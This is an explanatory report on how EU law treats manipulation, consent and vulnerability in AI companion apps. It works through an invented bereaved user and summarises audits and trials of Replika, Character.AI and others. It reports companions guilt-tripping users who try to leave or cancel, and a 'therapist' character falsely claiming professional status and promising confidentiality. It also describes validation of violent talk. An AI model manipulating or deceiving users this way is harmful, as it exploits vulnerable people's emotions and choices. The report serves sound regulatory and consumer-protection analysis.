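# Manipulation, consent and vulnerability in EU law on AI companions

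## AI companions and the EU rules that apply to them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets for ongoing, relationship-like conversation as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known examples. The user chooses a character, talks to it by text or voice, and often returns daily to discuss private matters. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from huge amounts of human writing to produce the likely next words of a text. Replika has had about 40 million users worldwide and Character.AI has about 20 million a month, according to figures in a report by DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the Paris university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the European consumer federation. There is no public count of their users in the EU.

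*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027, in press) cites research in which companions eased loneliness, and notes that most documented interactions do no harm. It also discusses suicides, some by teenagers, that allegedly resulted from conversations with such systems.

The EU has no law in force specifically on AI companions. Regulators, judges, consumer groups and companies' own lawyers have to assess them under general laws on AI, personal data, consumer protection and online platforms, which often don't fit them well. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) observes that its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

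### Companions and general assistants

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC define an AI companion by its marketing, as a product that promises companionship and emotional support as a primary use. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions, draft letters and write code, and their makers do not sell them mainly as friends. Anyone can apply this test by reading the app-store page, but it doesn't quite fit the two organisations' own sample. They count Snapchat's My AI as a companion, although Snapchat presents it as a source of trivia answers, gift ideas and dinner suggestions. The definition has to include design as well as marketing, because My AI resembles a companion mostly through design features such as its fixed place at the top of the user's chat list, where a friend would be.

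If AI companions are defined by their design, they are harder to distinguish from general assistants. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, describe two trends in chatbots: personalisation, which adapts a system to a user based on stored information about them, and personality, which gives it human-like traits. By mid-2025 the big general assistants had both. ChatGPT drew on a user's recent conversations and offered nine voices, each described as having its own temperament. Meta AI could learn from a passing mention that a user was vegan and apply that to later recipe suggestions. Microsoft's Copilot stored key facts about its users and had animated expressions for voice chats. Google let subscribers create their own versions of Gemini, such as an upbeat running coach, and a user could presumably create a devoted friend the same way.

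At that point, the difference between a general chatbot and a companion lies largely in how people use the product. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The survey covered both general chatbots and companions, so the figure can't show how many of these children confided in a general chatbot.

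None of the four main acts now in force has "AI companion" as a category. An assessor looks at what a system does to its user, so a general assistant that acts as a confidant faces the same tests as an app marketed as a companion. Marketing still matters as evidence of whom the company was trying to reach and what it promised them.

### Four features and how they work

Conversational memory is the storage of what a user disclosed, and what the system inferred from it, for use in later conversations. A language model does not retain a chat after it ends, so other software has to supply the earlier information. Within one chat, the software resends the conversation so far with every new message, up to the limit of the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). For longer spans, it may save short notes, such as "sleeps badly", and add them to the hidden instructions that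 precede each chat. It may instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which it splits old conversations into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then does the same with the new message and gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the message.

A company can also fine-tune the model by training it further on users' conversations. This changes the model itself, and Berrick and Gray warn that a person's data is difficult to delete once it has been used in training. A saved note is much easier to erase. Systems can also store inferences about things the user never typed, which is a separate problem. For example, a system might record an anxiety disorder after a few messages at 3 a.m. about a racing heart.

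Affective mirroring means replying in a way that reflects the user's mood and tone. A model can do this without a separate emotion detector because the user's message is part of the text it continues, and in the human writing it learned from, a sad message tends to get a gentle answer. Developers can strengthen the effect with hidden instructions to be warm. They also train models on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement highly. Roeingh notes that such training can make a chatbot feel relational even if it never calls itself a friend. In all three apps that SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC examined, users could also adjust the character's personality, attachment style or mood.

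Teo and colleagues call this emulated empathy. They argue that the debate on "emotional AI" has focused too much on systems that detect feelings and too little on systems that simulate care and so encourage users to confide in them. Mirroring builds rapport quickly, which is much of a companion's appeal, but it can also reinforce a user's despondency.

Anthropomorphic design covers names, faces, voices, claimed feelings and other cues that make a system seem human. Companies choose some of these cues, such as a photorealistic avatar or a typing rhythm that imitates human fingers. Others come from the language model. People often write "I missed you" to each other, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same sentence without anyone at the company having planned it. Teo and colleagues think developers may not be able to control this fully. They add that people attribute human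 qualities to things involuntarily, so users could still feel that someone is there even if a company removed every avatar. These limits on developers' control matter under the AI Act because its main ban on manipulation concerns "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques.

Constant availability is technically the simplest of the four, since a server can answer within seconds at any hour. Some apps also start conversations. After a set time or a period of inactivity, the software prompts the model to write a line, which the phone displays like a message from a friend. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC say this may lead to compulsive use and lost sleep, but they cite only one article, on delusions and chatbot use.

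These features have a stronger effect in combination. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a companion about feeling lonely. The next day, the companion brings this up, claims to have missed the child and offers to stay forever. Each message looks harmless, but over months such messages may produce emotional dependence, in which the user relies on the system for emotional support and finds it hard to cut back even when it does harm. An assessor who reads only one evening's transcript could easily miss this dependence.

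### An invented case: Lena

Lena is an invented user of an invented companion app. She is 34, lives in the EU, was bereaved in January and has no diagnosis. Her subscription costs €70 a year, and by week 6 she talks to the app for two hours a night. She has told it about her panic attacks and has stopped seeing a friend. When she tries to cancel, the app replies that it will be lonely without her, and she renews.

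Lena's case involves no suicide, no child and little money, so the outcome depends on how the legal tests apply. She doesn't know whether an employee wrote the line about loneliness or the model generated it, or whether every customer who tries to cancel gets a similar message. A real complainant probably wouldn't know these things either.

### The four laws in force

The AI Act is a product safety law for AI systems, meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider is a firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is a firm that uses a system professionally. The company that supplies Lena's app under its own brand is a provider even if it rents the language model from another firm. Lena is neither a provider nor a deployer because she uses the app privately. Article 5 of the Act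 bans a short list of practices, and two of the bans are relevant to companions. One covers manipulation and deception, and the other covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how its rules take effect.

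The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's rights over information about themselves. It applies to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, who handle the data for them. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. A controller needs one of several legal bases, such as consent, for everything it does with personal data. Stricter rules apply to special category data, including health data such as Lena's messages about her panic attacks. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because Luka had failed to identify a legal basis, according to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC.

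The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 binds traders in their dealings with consumers and protects consumers' economic choices from misleading and aggressive practices. Its central concept is the transactional decision, which is a consumer's decision about buying, paying for, keeping or ending a product or service. Lena's decision to renew is one. The usual standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Because the UCPD is a directive, national consumer authorities and courts apply it through the national laws that put it into effect, so Lena's route to a remedy depends partly on where she lives.

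The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries and platforms to make the online environment safe and transparent. The law firm AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* contrasts it with consumer law, which applies to commercial practices wherever they occur. Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. National coordinators supervise most services, and the European Commission takes the lead on the very large ones. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA (European Commission, 2026).

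Whether the DSA covers a stand-alone companion is unsettled. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, and a private chat with a bot does not clearly fit that definition. The case for covering My AI is stronger because it is part of Snapchat. The campaign group CCDH (2026) has asked the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots, which suggests that the law is currently unclear. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that even on a platform, Article 25 does not apply where the UCPD or the GDPR already covers the practice. The DSA therefore probably adds little in Lena's case.

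Two proposals from autumn 2026 would change the rules that apply to AI companions, but neither is binding yet. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* covers minors. The Digital Fairness Act, announced in the Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), covers consumers generally.

| Act | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | In force; the Article 5 bans have applied since February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of listed vulnerabilities |
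| GDPR (2016) | In force; applicable since May 2018 | Governs what the company may do with chats, stored memories and inferences |
| UCPD (2005) | In force through national laws | Prohibits misleading and aggressive practices around sign-up, payment and cancellation |
| DSA (2022) | In force; coverage of stand-alone chatbots unsettled | Prohibits manipulative interfaces on online platforms |
| KIDS Act | Proposal of 17 September 2026 | Would make providers avoid designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent and would limit memory by default, according to Roeingh |
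| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal of 11 November 2026 | Would replace the UCPD with a directly applicable regulation, 12 months after entry into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog |

### Three words with several legal meanings

In EU law, whether the app manipulated Lena, whether she consented and whether she is vulnerable all depend on the statute, because each statute sets different conditions for the same word or a near-synonym.

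Manipulation is the least consistently defined of these concepts. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort" among the terms that EU acts use for dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, and reports that this variety confuses companies. The legal tests differ too. The AI Act's ban requires a manipulative or deceptive technique, material distortion (influence strong enough to make people act or decide as they otherwise would not have) and significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely. The UCPD has no such harm threshold, but the practice must bear on a transactional decision. The GDPR contains no general ban on manipulation, though pressure on a user can invalidate her consent. The line about loneliness could therefore be unlawful sales pressure and still fall outside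 the AI Act's ban.

Consent has at least two legal meanings here. When Lena subscribed, she agreed to a contract to pay €70 for a year of service. That contract does not let the company use her data however it likes. If the company relies on consent to process her data, the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. Lena can withdraw this consent while her subscription continues. Her willingness to open the app every night is neither kind of consent, though most people would call it consent too.

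The statutes differ in which vulnerabilities they list. The AI Act's ban on exploitation covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The UCPD's provision on vulnerable groups refers to mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The GDPR gives children special protection but has no comparable list for adults. Lena is not a child, has no diagnosis and, as far as the facts show, is not poor. Her vulnerability is situational, meaning that it comes from her circumstances at the time rather than from membership of a fixed group.

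Part of the vulnerability may also come from the app. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that arise through continuing interaction and that nobody could have fully specified beforehand. Lena was already grieving when she subscribed. She later began spending two hours a night on the app and lost a friendship, so a check on the day she signed up would have found only the grief.

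### The order of the questions

Before anything else, an assessor identifies the company responsible and the capacities in which the law binds it. One firm can be a provider under the AI Act, a controller under the GDPR and a trader under the UCPD all at once. The substantive questions then run roughly as follows:

1. What does the system do, over weeks as well as in a single chat?
2. Does its influence amount to prohibited manipulation under the AI Act?
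3. Does it put unfair pressure on a decision to buy, keep or cancel?
4. Is the user vulnerable in the sense of the statute at issue, and does that change the answer on manipulation or sales pressure?
5. Does the company have valid consent, or another legal basis, for its use of the data?
6. Did the company tell the user that she was talking to a machine, and does that cure anything?
7. Is the user a minor, so that stricter rules apply?
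8. What can the user or an authority prove, and what remedy follows?

The facts come first because every later test depends on them. The AI Act comes before consumer law because Article 5 determines whether anyone may supply the system in that form, while a consumer claim may concern only one cancellation screen. Vulnerability could reasonably come earlier, but each statute defines it differently. An assessor who starts there has to ask for what purpose the user is vulnerable, which leads back to manipulation or sales pressure. If the user is a child, the assessor would consider age first.

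Each question has to be answered separately. Even if Lena cannot show significant harm, she may still have a good complaint about the renewal, or about what the company did with the record of her panic attacks.

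## Testing a companion app: methods and findings

A screenshot can show that Lena's app once told her it would be lonely without her. She would need other evidence to show whether other customers get the same message (the technique), whether it led her to renew (its effect on behaviour), and whether the nightly use has harmed her. All three matter under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but only the first two under the UCPD.

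An assessor can establish which techniques an app uses by testing it. Testing makes it much harder to establish their effects on users or any resulting harm, because the tester is only pretending to be lonely. For evidence of effects and harm, the assessor depends on experiments with real people, most of which used other chatbots.

### What to record, for how long and with which profiles

Testers should start recording on the app-store page and continue through sign-up, since the company's promises, default settings and questions to new users are all evidence. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) found that Replika's sign-up includes a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health. A company that asks about mental health at sign-up can't easily argue later that it had no idea a user might be vulnerable.

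To test conversational memory, the tester mentions one unusual fact, such as a dead relative's favourite song, and never repeats it. The tester then checks the log to see when the app brings up the song and what else is on the screen. A tester can also describe symptoms without naming a condition and see whether the app names one, which would show that it had inferred the condition.

The tester copies in full the app's replies to messages expressing distress and notes whether the app suggested contacting a helpline or a real person. The log should separate at least three kinds of goodbye: ending the evening's chat, telling the character that one means to cancel, and pressing the cancel button in the settings. A language model writes the chat replies, while a cancellation screen normally has fixed text, so a plea to stay may come from a different source in each.

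Payment prompts can seem to target emotional moments when they don't. If eight out of ten subscription offers follow an emotional message, but eight out of ten of the tester's messages were emotional, then an offer is equally likely after either kind of message. The tester therefore needs some neutral conversations, about the weather or a train timetable, for comparison.

The length of a test depends on the behaviour being tested. A tester can collect replies to goodbyes in an afternoon. Unsolicited notifications take a day or two to observe, and it is easy to copy Rauh and colleagues' method of leaving each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours. Changes in the relationship take weeks to observe.

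User profiles should differ in only one respect at a time. If, over enough repeated comparisons, the app treats a bereaved 34-year-old differently from an otherwise identical user, the bereavement is the likely reason. A single pair of chats is very weak evidence because language models give varying answers to the same message.

### Three personas, three apps

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC ran their test in two periods, from 5 December 2025 to 2 January 2026 and from 16 to 30 January. They invented three users. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend-like experience, used Replika. Maya, who wanted advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, used a "therapist" character on Character.AI. Anna, a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. Sessions lasted about 30 minutes, and the testers improvised so that the chats would resemble real use.

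Replika began flirting once Mark turned to personal subjects, although its relationship setting was still "friend", the only free one. It proposed dates, imagined hotel stays and built up a shared story. The testers report that this happened without an explicit request. But in the exchange that opens their report, the user asks the app to be his girlfriend, and the app accepts and says it had been thinking of asking him. Mark's profile was also that of a man looking for a girlfriend. The test is therefore decent evidence that Replika goes along with romance and adds to it, but weaker evidence that it would press romance on someone who wanted a friend.

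Replika also became less cautious about violence over time. In the early sessions it rejected violent role play and stressed consent. Later it contributed suggestions to Mark's imagined kidnappings and "pranks", and when he said during a romantic chat that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. A one-evening test would have recorded only the objections. Replika handled suicidal thoughts better. It became distant at the first hint of self-harm and sent helpline details when Mark confirmed the thoughts.

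The testers found that Replika reserved voice messages, selfies, sexual content and "secret messages" for subscribers, and that offers to upgrade came increasingly at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. The character's own messages did not seem to take the offers into account. The timing doesn't prove that the software detects emotion and times its offers to match. If a selfie is a paid feature, the offer appears whenever the conversation reaches a selfie, which tends to happen when the conversation is intimate, so the user sees the offer at that moment either way. My AI hardly promoted its paid version in the chat. Character.AI applied little direct pressure to pay, but it sent emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity.

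Character.AI's "therapist" produced the most troubling result for a vulnerable user. The character claimed to specialise in domestic violence, spoke of its professional obligations, and alternated between claiming and denying that it was a real professional. It promised Maya confidentiality even when she described serious danger. When she mentioned a child in the violent home, its tone didn't change, and it didn't suggest contacting child protection services or the police. A small notice below the text box did remind her throughout that she was talking to an AI.

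The apps relied on users to declare their own age. Character.AI (minimum age 16) and My AI (13) refused an under-age sign-up but then accepted the same email address with an older age, though Character.AI required an extra step. Replika (18) permanently blocked the address. When a persona hinted during a chat at being younger than declared, Character.AI and My AI continued as before, while Replika stopped and asked the user to confirm that they were over 18.

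The main weakness of the design is that each persona used only one app, so the effects of the app and the persona can't be separated. My AI looked the most cautious of the three, but it was also the only one talking to a minor, and it might behave differently with an adult. Character.AI's therapist never became romantic, but Maya wasn't looking for romance. Separating the two effects would require testing all nine combinations of persona and app, and Anna could use some of the apps only by lying about her age.

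The test included a review of the three privacy policies. The testers warn that models change quickly and that invented users may weaken or exaggerate an effect. They report descriptions and excerpts but no rates, so the test can support a claim that a practice occurs, but not a claim about how often.

### Counting design features in five apps

Rauh and colleagues tried to make the inspection more systematic. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they selected those that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise a character, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a fixed script in each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The script had three rounds, covering sign-up, free use and paid use, and ended with cancelling the subscription.

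The team then coded the recordings. They defined a dark pattern as an interface that changes the user's choices, or manipulates the flow of information, in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. They answered yes-or-no questions about each element on the screen, including whether it left out necessary information, whether part of it was misleading, and whether it presented the options unequally, such as with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Other questions covered anthropomorphic design, for instance whether the app presented the character as having emotions or hunger, or as able to act in the physical world. Everyone coded the first round together, and after that two people coded each app independently and met to compare their results.

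The researchers counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned information, 100 concerned choices and 89 fitted neither category. Replika had the most (63) and Nomi the fewest (50). Some examples are quite specific to companion apps. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, and when the user clicked to see them, it showed an offer to upgrade. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page, so that anyone collecting them would see the prices again.

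The team also counted 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, including 58 in Paradot and 51 in Replika. Of these, 61 implied that the character had inner states such as feelings or desires. The researchers traced 67 instances to the interface and 84 to text or images that a model had generated, and couldn't classify the other 20. This split helps an assessor separate what a company designed from what its model may have produced without the company planning it.

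The totals need careful reading because the coders aimed for broad coverage rather than full agreement. They disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, including 11 of the 89 that fitted neither heading. The count is also unweighted, so a tiny X button counts as much as a false statement. The definition ignores intent, so a high score can't by itself show that a company acted "purposefully" in the AI Act's sense.

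A small part of this study comes closest to Lena's case. The researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika asked why the user wanted to cancel, and Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Rauh and colleagues stress that these are single messages, but the replies show that pleas like the one Lena received occur in ordinary use.

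User complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. The same team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews and found many that mentioned crashes or the characters' poor memory. Dark patterns were harder to find in the reviews, partly because people often don't notice them.

### How apps answer a goodbye

For goodbyes there is an actual rate. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o model play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges of messages, the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers kept the app's reply. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

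- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving hurts the character
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, used none in 200 replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The abstract describes the farewells as real, although the user's messages came from GPT-4o and a list of stock phrases. Many real users also leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, only 11.5%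 to 23.2% contained a farewell, though the share exceeded half in the longest conversations.

An assessor can use these rates to decide how many goodbyes to test. At Chai's rate of 13.5%, a tester who says goodbye ten times has nearly a one-in-four chance of seeing no manipulation. With thirty goodbyes, that chance falls to about 1%. Flourish showed no manipulation in 200 goodbyes, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 1.5%.

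The same researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion, sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones copied from the audit. After the neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the reply hinted that the character had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. These effects are large by the usual statistical standards (standardised differences of 1.02 and 1.31), but the extra time was less than a minute and a half.

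Lena's message belongs with the replies that imply hurt. The version in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It kept people in the chat for 42 seconds, a much smaller effect (0.38). Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment didn't for any of the tactics. Many people also kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Guilt had no measurable effect, but the researchers hadn't expected one after a single short chat with an unfamiliar companion.

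They also compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats in a sample of 1,160, using only the "one more thing" reply. Chat length made no difference. So this tactic doesn't need an established relationship to work, although 15 minutes is too short to test what effect six weeks of chats might have.

In the last experiment, the researchers showed 1,137 people an exchange with a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after the "I need you" reply. For most people, a needy message seems to be a reason to leave, and a company could cite this against Lena's claim that such a message made her stay. Lena could answer that these people were reading about a stranger's app, while she was grieving and had confided in hers for weeks. That difference could plausibly matter, but the experiment didn't test it.

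The "one more thing" reply produced no such backlash. Julian De Freitas told Karpas, in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His data are a little less clear-cut. Readers rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the company.

### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

Some of the evidence on loneliness favours companions, and part of it comes from the same research group. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues found earlier that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and they linked the relief to users' sense of being heard. Their data include 314 people who talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. An assessor who omits this evidence will misrepresent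 the product, and the company's lawyers will raise it.

Over longer periods, the benefit is harder to find. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect or a large effect on a few people.

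The largest trial, a British study by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) titled *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers turned the model's relationship-seeking behaviour up or down by directly adjusting its internal activity. At high settings it was warm, claimed feelings and showed an interest in its bond with the user, while at low settings it was formal and distant. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

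Compared with the distant versions, the relationship-seeking versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also increased people's wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. People found them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the highest one.

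None of this measurably changed people's health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and distant versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 and not significant. Access to earlier chats also had mostly null effects, which is surprising because critics often name memory as a cause of attachment. This may be because people thought the warm models remembered them even when those models had no memory of earlier sessions.

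Kirk and colleagues also give a "number needed to harm" of 23. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers regard this pattern as a sign of dependency forming, but it isn't a diagnosis. The number fell to 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. An assessor shouldn't treat either figure as significant harm under the AI Act just because the statistic has "harm" in its name.

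*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voices, to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

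This trial's most quoted finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a five-point scale. More importantly, the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for people's starting scores, but a bad month could still have made someone lonelier and also led them to use the chatbot more.

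The randomised comparisons are less alarming. At average use, both voices led to slightly less dependence than text, although a voice seems more human. Personal conversations also led to slightly less dependence than freely chosen topics. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance, but their comparison was with conversations about politics, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

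Surveys also leave the direction of causation unclear. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), which surveyed active users of companion apps, reports no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to the app because their networks were already small. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human contact, which is the pattern one would worry about in Lena's case.

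None of these trials closely matches Lena's situation. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 28 minutes a day, while Lena spends two hours a night. An average effect of zero among people who chat for a few minutes doesn't rule out harm to someone like her, but it doesn't help her prove it either.

### Which legal elements the evidence supports

| Type of study | Technique | Effect on behaviour | Harm |
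|---|---|---|---|
| Persona test (SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC) | Shows that a practice occurs | No, since the users are invented | No |
| Coded walk-through (Rauh and colleagues) | Shows what a new user meets, up to cancellation | No | No |
| Repeated goodbyes (De Freitas and colleagues) | Shows how often a tactic occurs in a named app | No | No |
| Experiment with copied replies (De Freitas and colleagues) | Takes real tactics out of their apps | Yes, in seconds and messages | Not measured |
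| Trials over several weeks (Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano) | Vary a general style, voice, topic or whole app | Partly, through attachment and the wish for more | Measured, with no clear average harm from companion-like design |
| Surveys of users (*Chatbot Companionship*) | No | Associations only | Associations only |

An assessor can combine these, for example by showing that the app under review uses a tactic and citing an experiment on how that tactic affects people. But none of these studies measured whether a message made a paying customer renew, and none traced significant harm to a particular tactic in a particular app. They also don't show how the tactics arise. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether manipulative goodbyes come from the developers' instructions, later training or optimisation of the model, and outsiders can rarely find out.

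### A test log for Lena's app

The assessor creates two profiles. One copies Lena, who is 34, recently bereaved and has panic attacks. The other is the same age and equally talkative but has no bereavement or panic attacks. Each profile gets two paid accounts on Lena's app and two on a rival app, so that the assessor can separate the app's effect from the profile's. Eight accounts at half an hour each make four hours of chat an evening, so a language model may have to write some of the testers' messages. The test runs for six weeks because after six weeks Lena was using the app for two hours a night.

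| When | What the tester does | What goes into the log | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Signs up and pays | Promises, questions about mood or loss, default settings, first message | Technique; what the company knew about the user |
| Day 2 | Mentions the favourite song once (a relative's for the bereaved profile, a friend's for the other) | Date and setting of each later mention by the app | Technique: use of memory |
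| Days 10 and 30 | The bereaved profile describes a racing heart at 3 a.m. without naming panic; the other describes a dull evening | Full reply, any diagnosis, any referral, any payment prompt in the next ten messages | Technique; inferences about health |
| Once a week | Mentions a plan to see a friend | Whether the app encourages the plan, ignores it or competes with it | Technique: isolation |
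| Day 20 | Stays away for 4 hours, then for 25 | Number and wording of notifications | Technique: pressure to return |
| Any time | Says goodnight in 30 fresh chats per profile on each app | Replies that two people have coded separately under the six tactics | Technique, with a rate |
| Day 42 | Announces in the chat that she is cancelling, then cancels in the settings | Every message and screen, number of steps, any discount | Technique at a transactional decision |
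| Throughout | Notes every payment prompt, in emotional and dull chats alike | The five messages before each prompt | Whether offers cluster at emotional moments |

Evidence of the effects has to come from Lena's own records: her phone's screen-time figures, the dates of her messages to the friend she stopped seeing, and the record of what she did in the minutes between the plea and the renewal.

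Four real cancellations are too few to estimate reliably how often the app responds with a plea about loneliness. Thirty would cost €2,100 in subscriptions, so the assessor may add thirty fresh chats in which a tester only announces a cancellation, and keep those results separate. If both profiles get the plea equally often, the app probably isn't singling out bereaved users. If the plea is identical across accounts, someone at the company probably wrote or approved it. Varied wording suggests that the model produced it, though a hidden instruction to discourage cancellations would lead to the same variation.

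## Deciding whether a chatbot manipulates under the AI Act

Suppose six weeks of testing show that Lena's app regularly pleads with customers who try to leave. Most people who read the log would call that manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers much less than the everyday word does. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions:

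1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

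All four conditions must hold at once, and a plausible causal link must run from the technique through the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition, which is sensible because a complaint can look reasonable on each of the four and still fail if they aren't causally linked.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

The European Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In paragraph 57, the Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because breaches are so serious and carry the Act's highest fines. Elsewhere in the guidelines it reads several words fairly broadly, and a company's lawyers can cite paragraph 57 against each of those readings.

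AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement action over any prohibited practice up to April 2026. There may have been decisions since, so an assessor should check with the national authority. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines appear to remain its reading of Article 5(1)(a). The Commission promised to review them regularly, but the July 2026 guidance that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes concerns high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its public explanation, *Prohibited practices*, on the February 2025 guidelines.

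Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes two new bans in Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The first could apply to a companion that produces explicit pictures of a user's former partner, but both are separate from the ban on manipulation.

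### Placing on the market and use

The first condition is rarely in dispute for a commercial companion. According to the European Commission, an app can meet it whether it is free or paid, and whether people download it or use it through the cloud. A provider outside the EU is covered if it places the app on the EU market, and an open-source licence does not exempt it.

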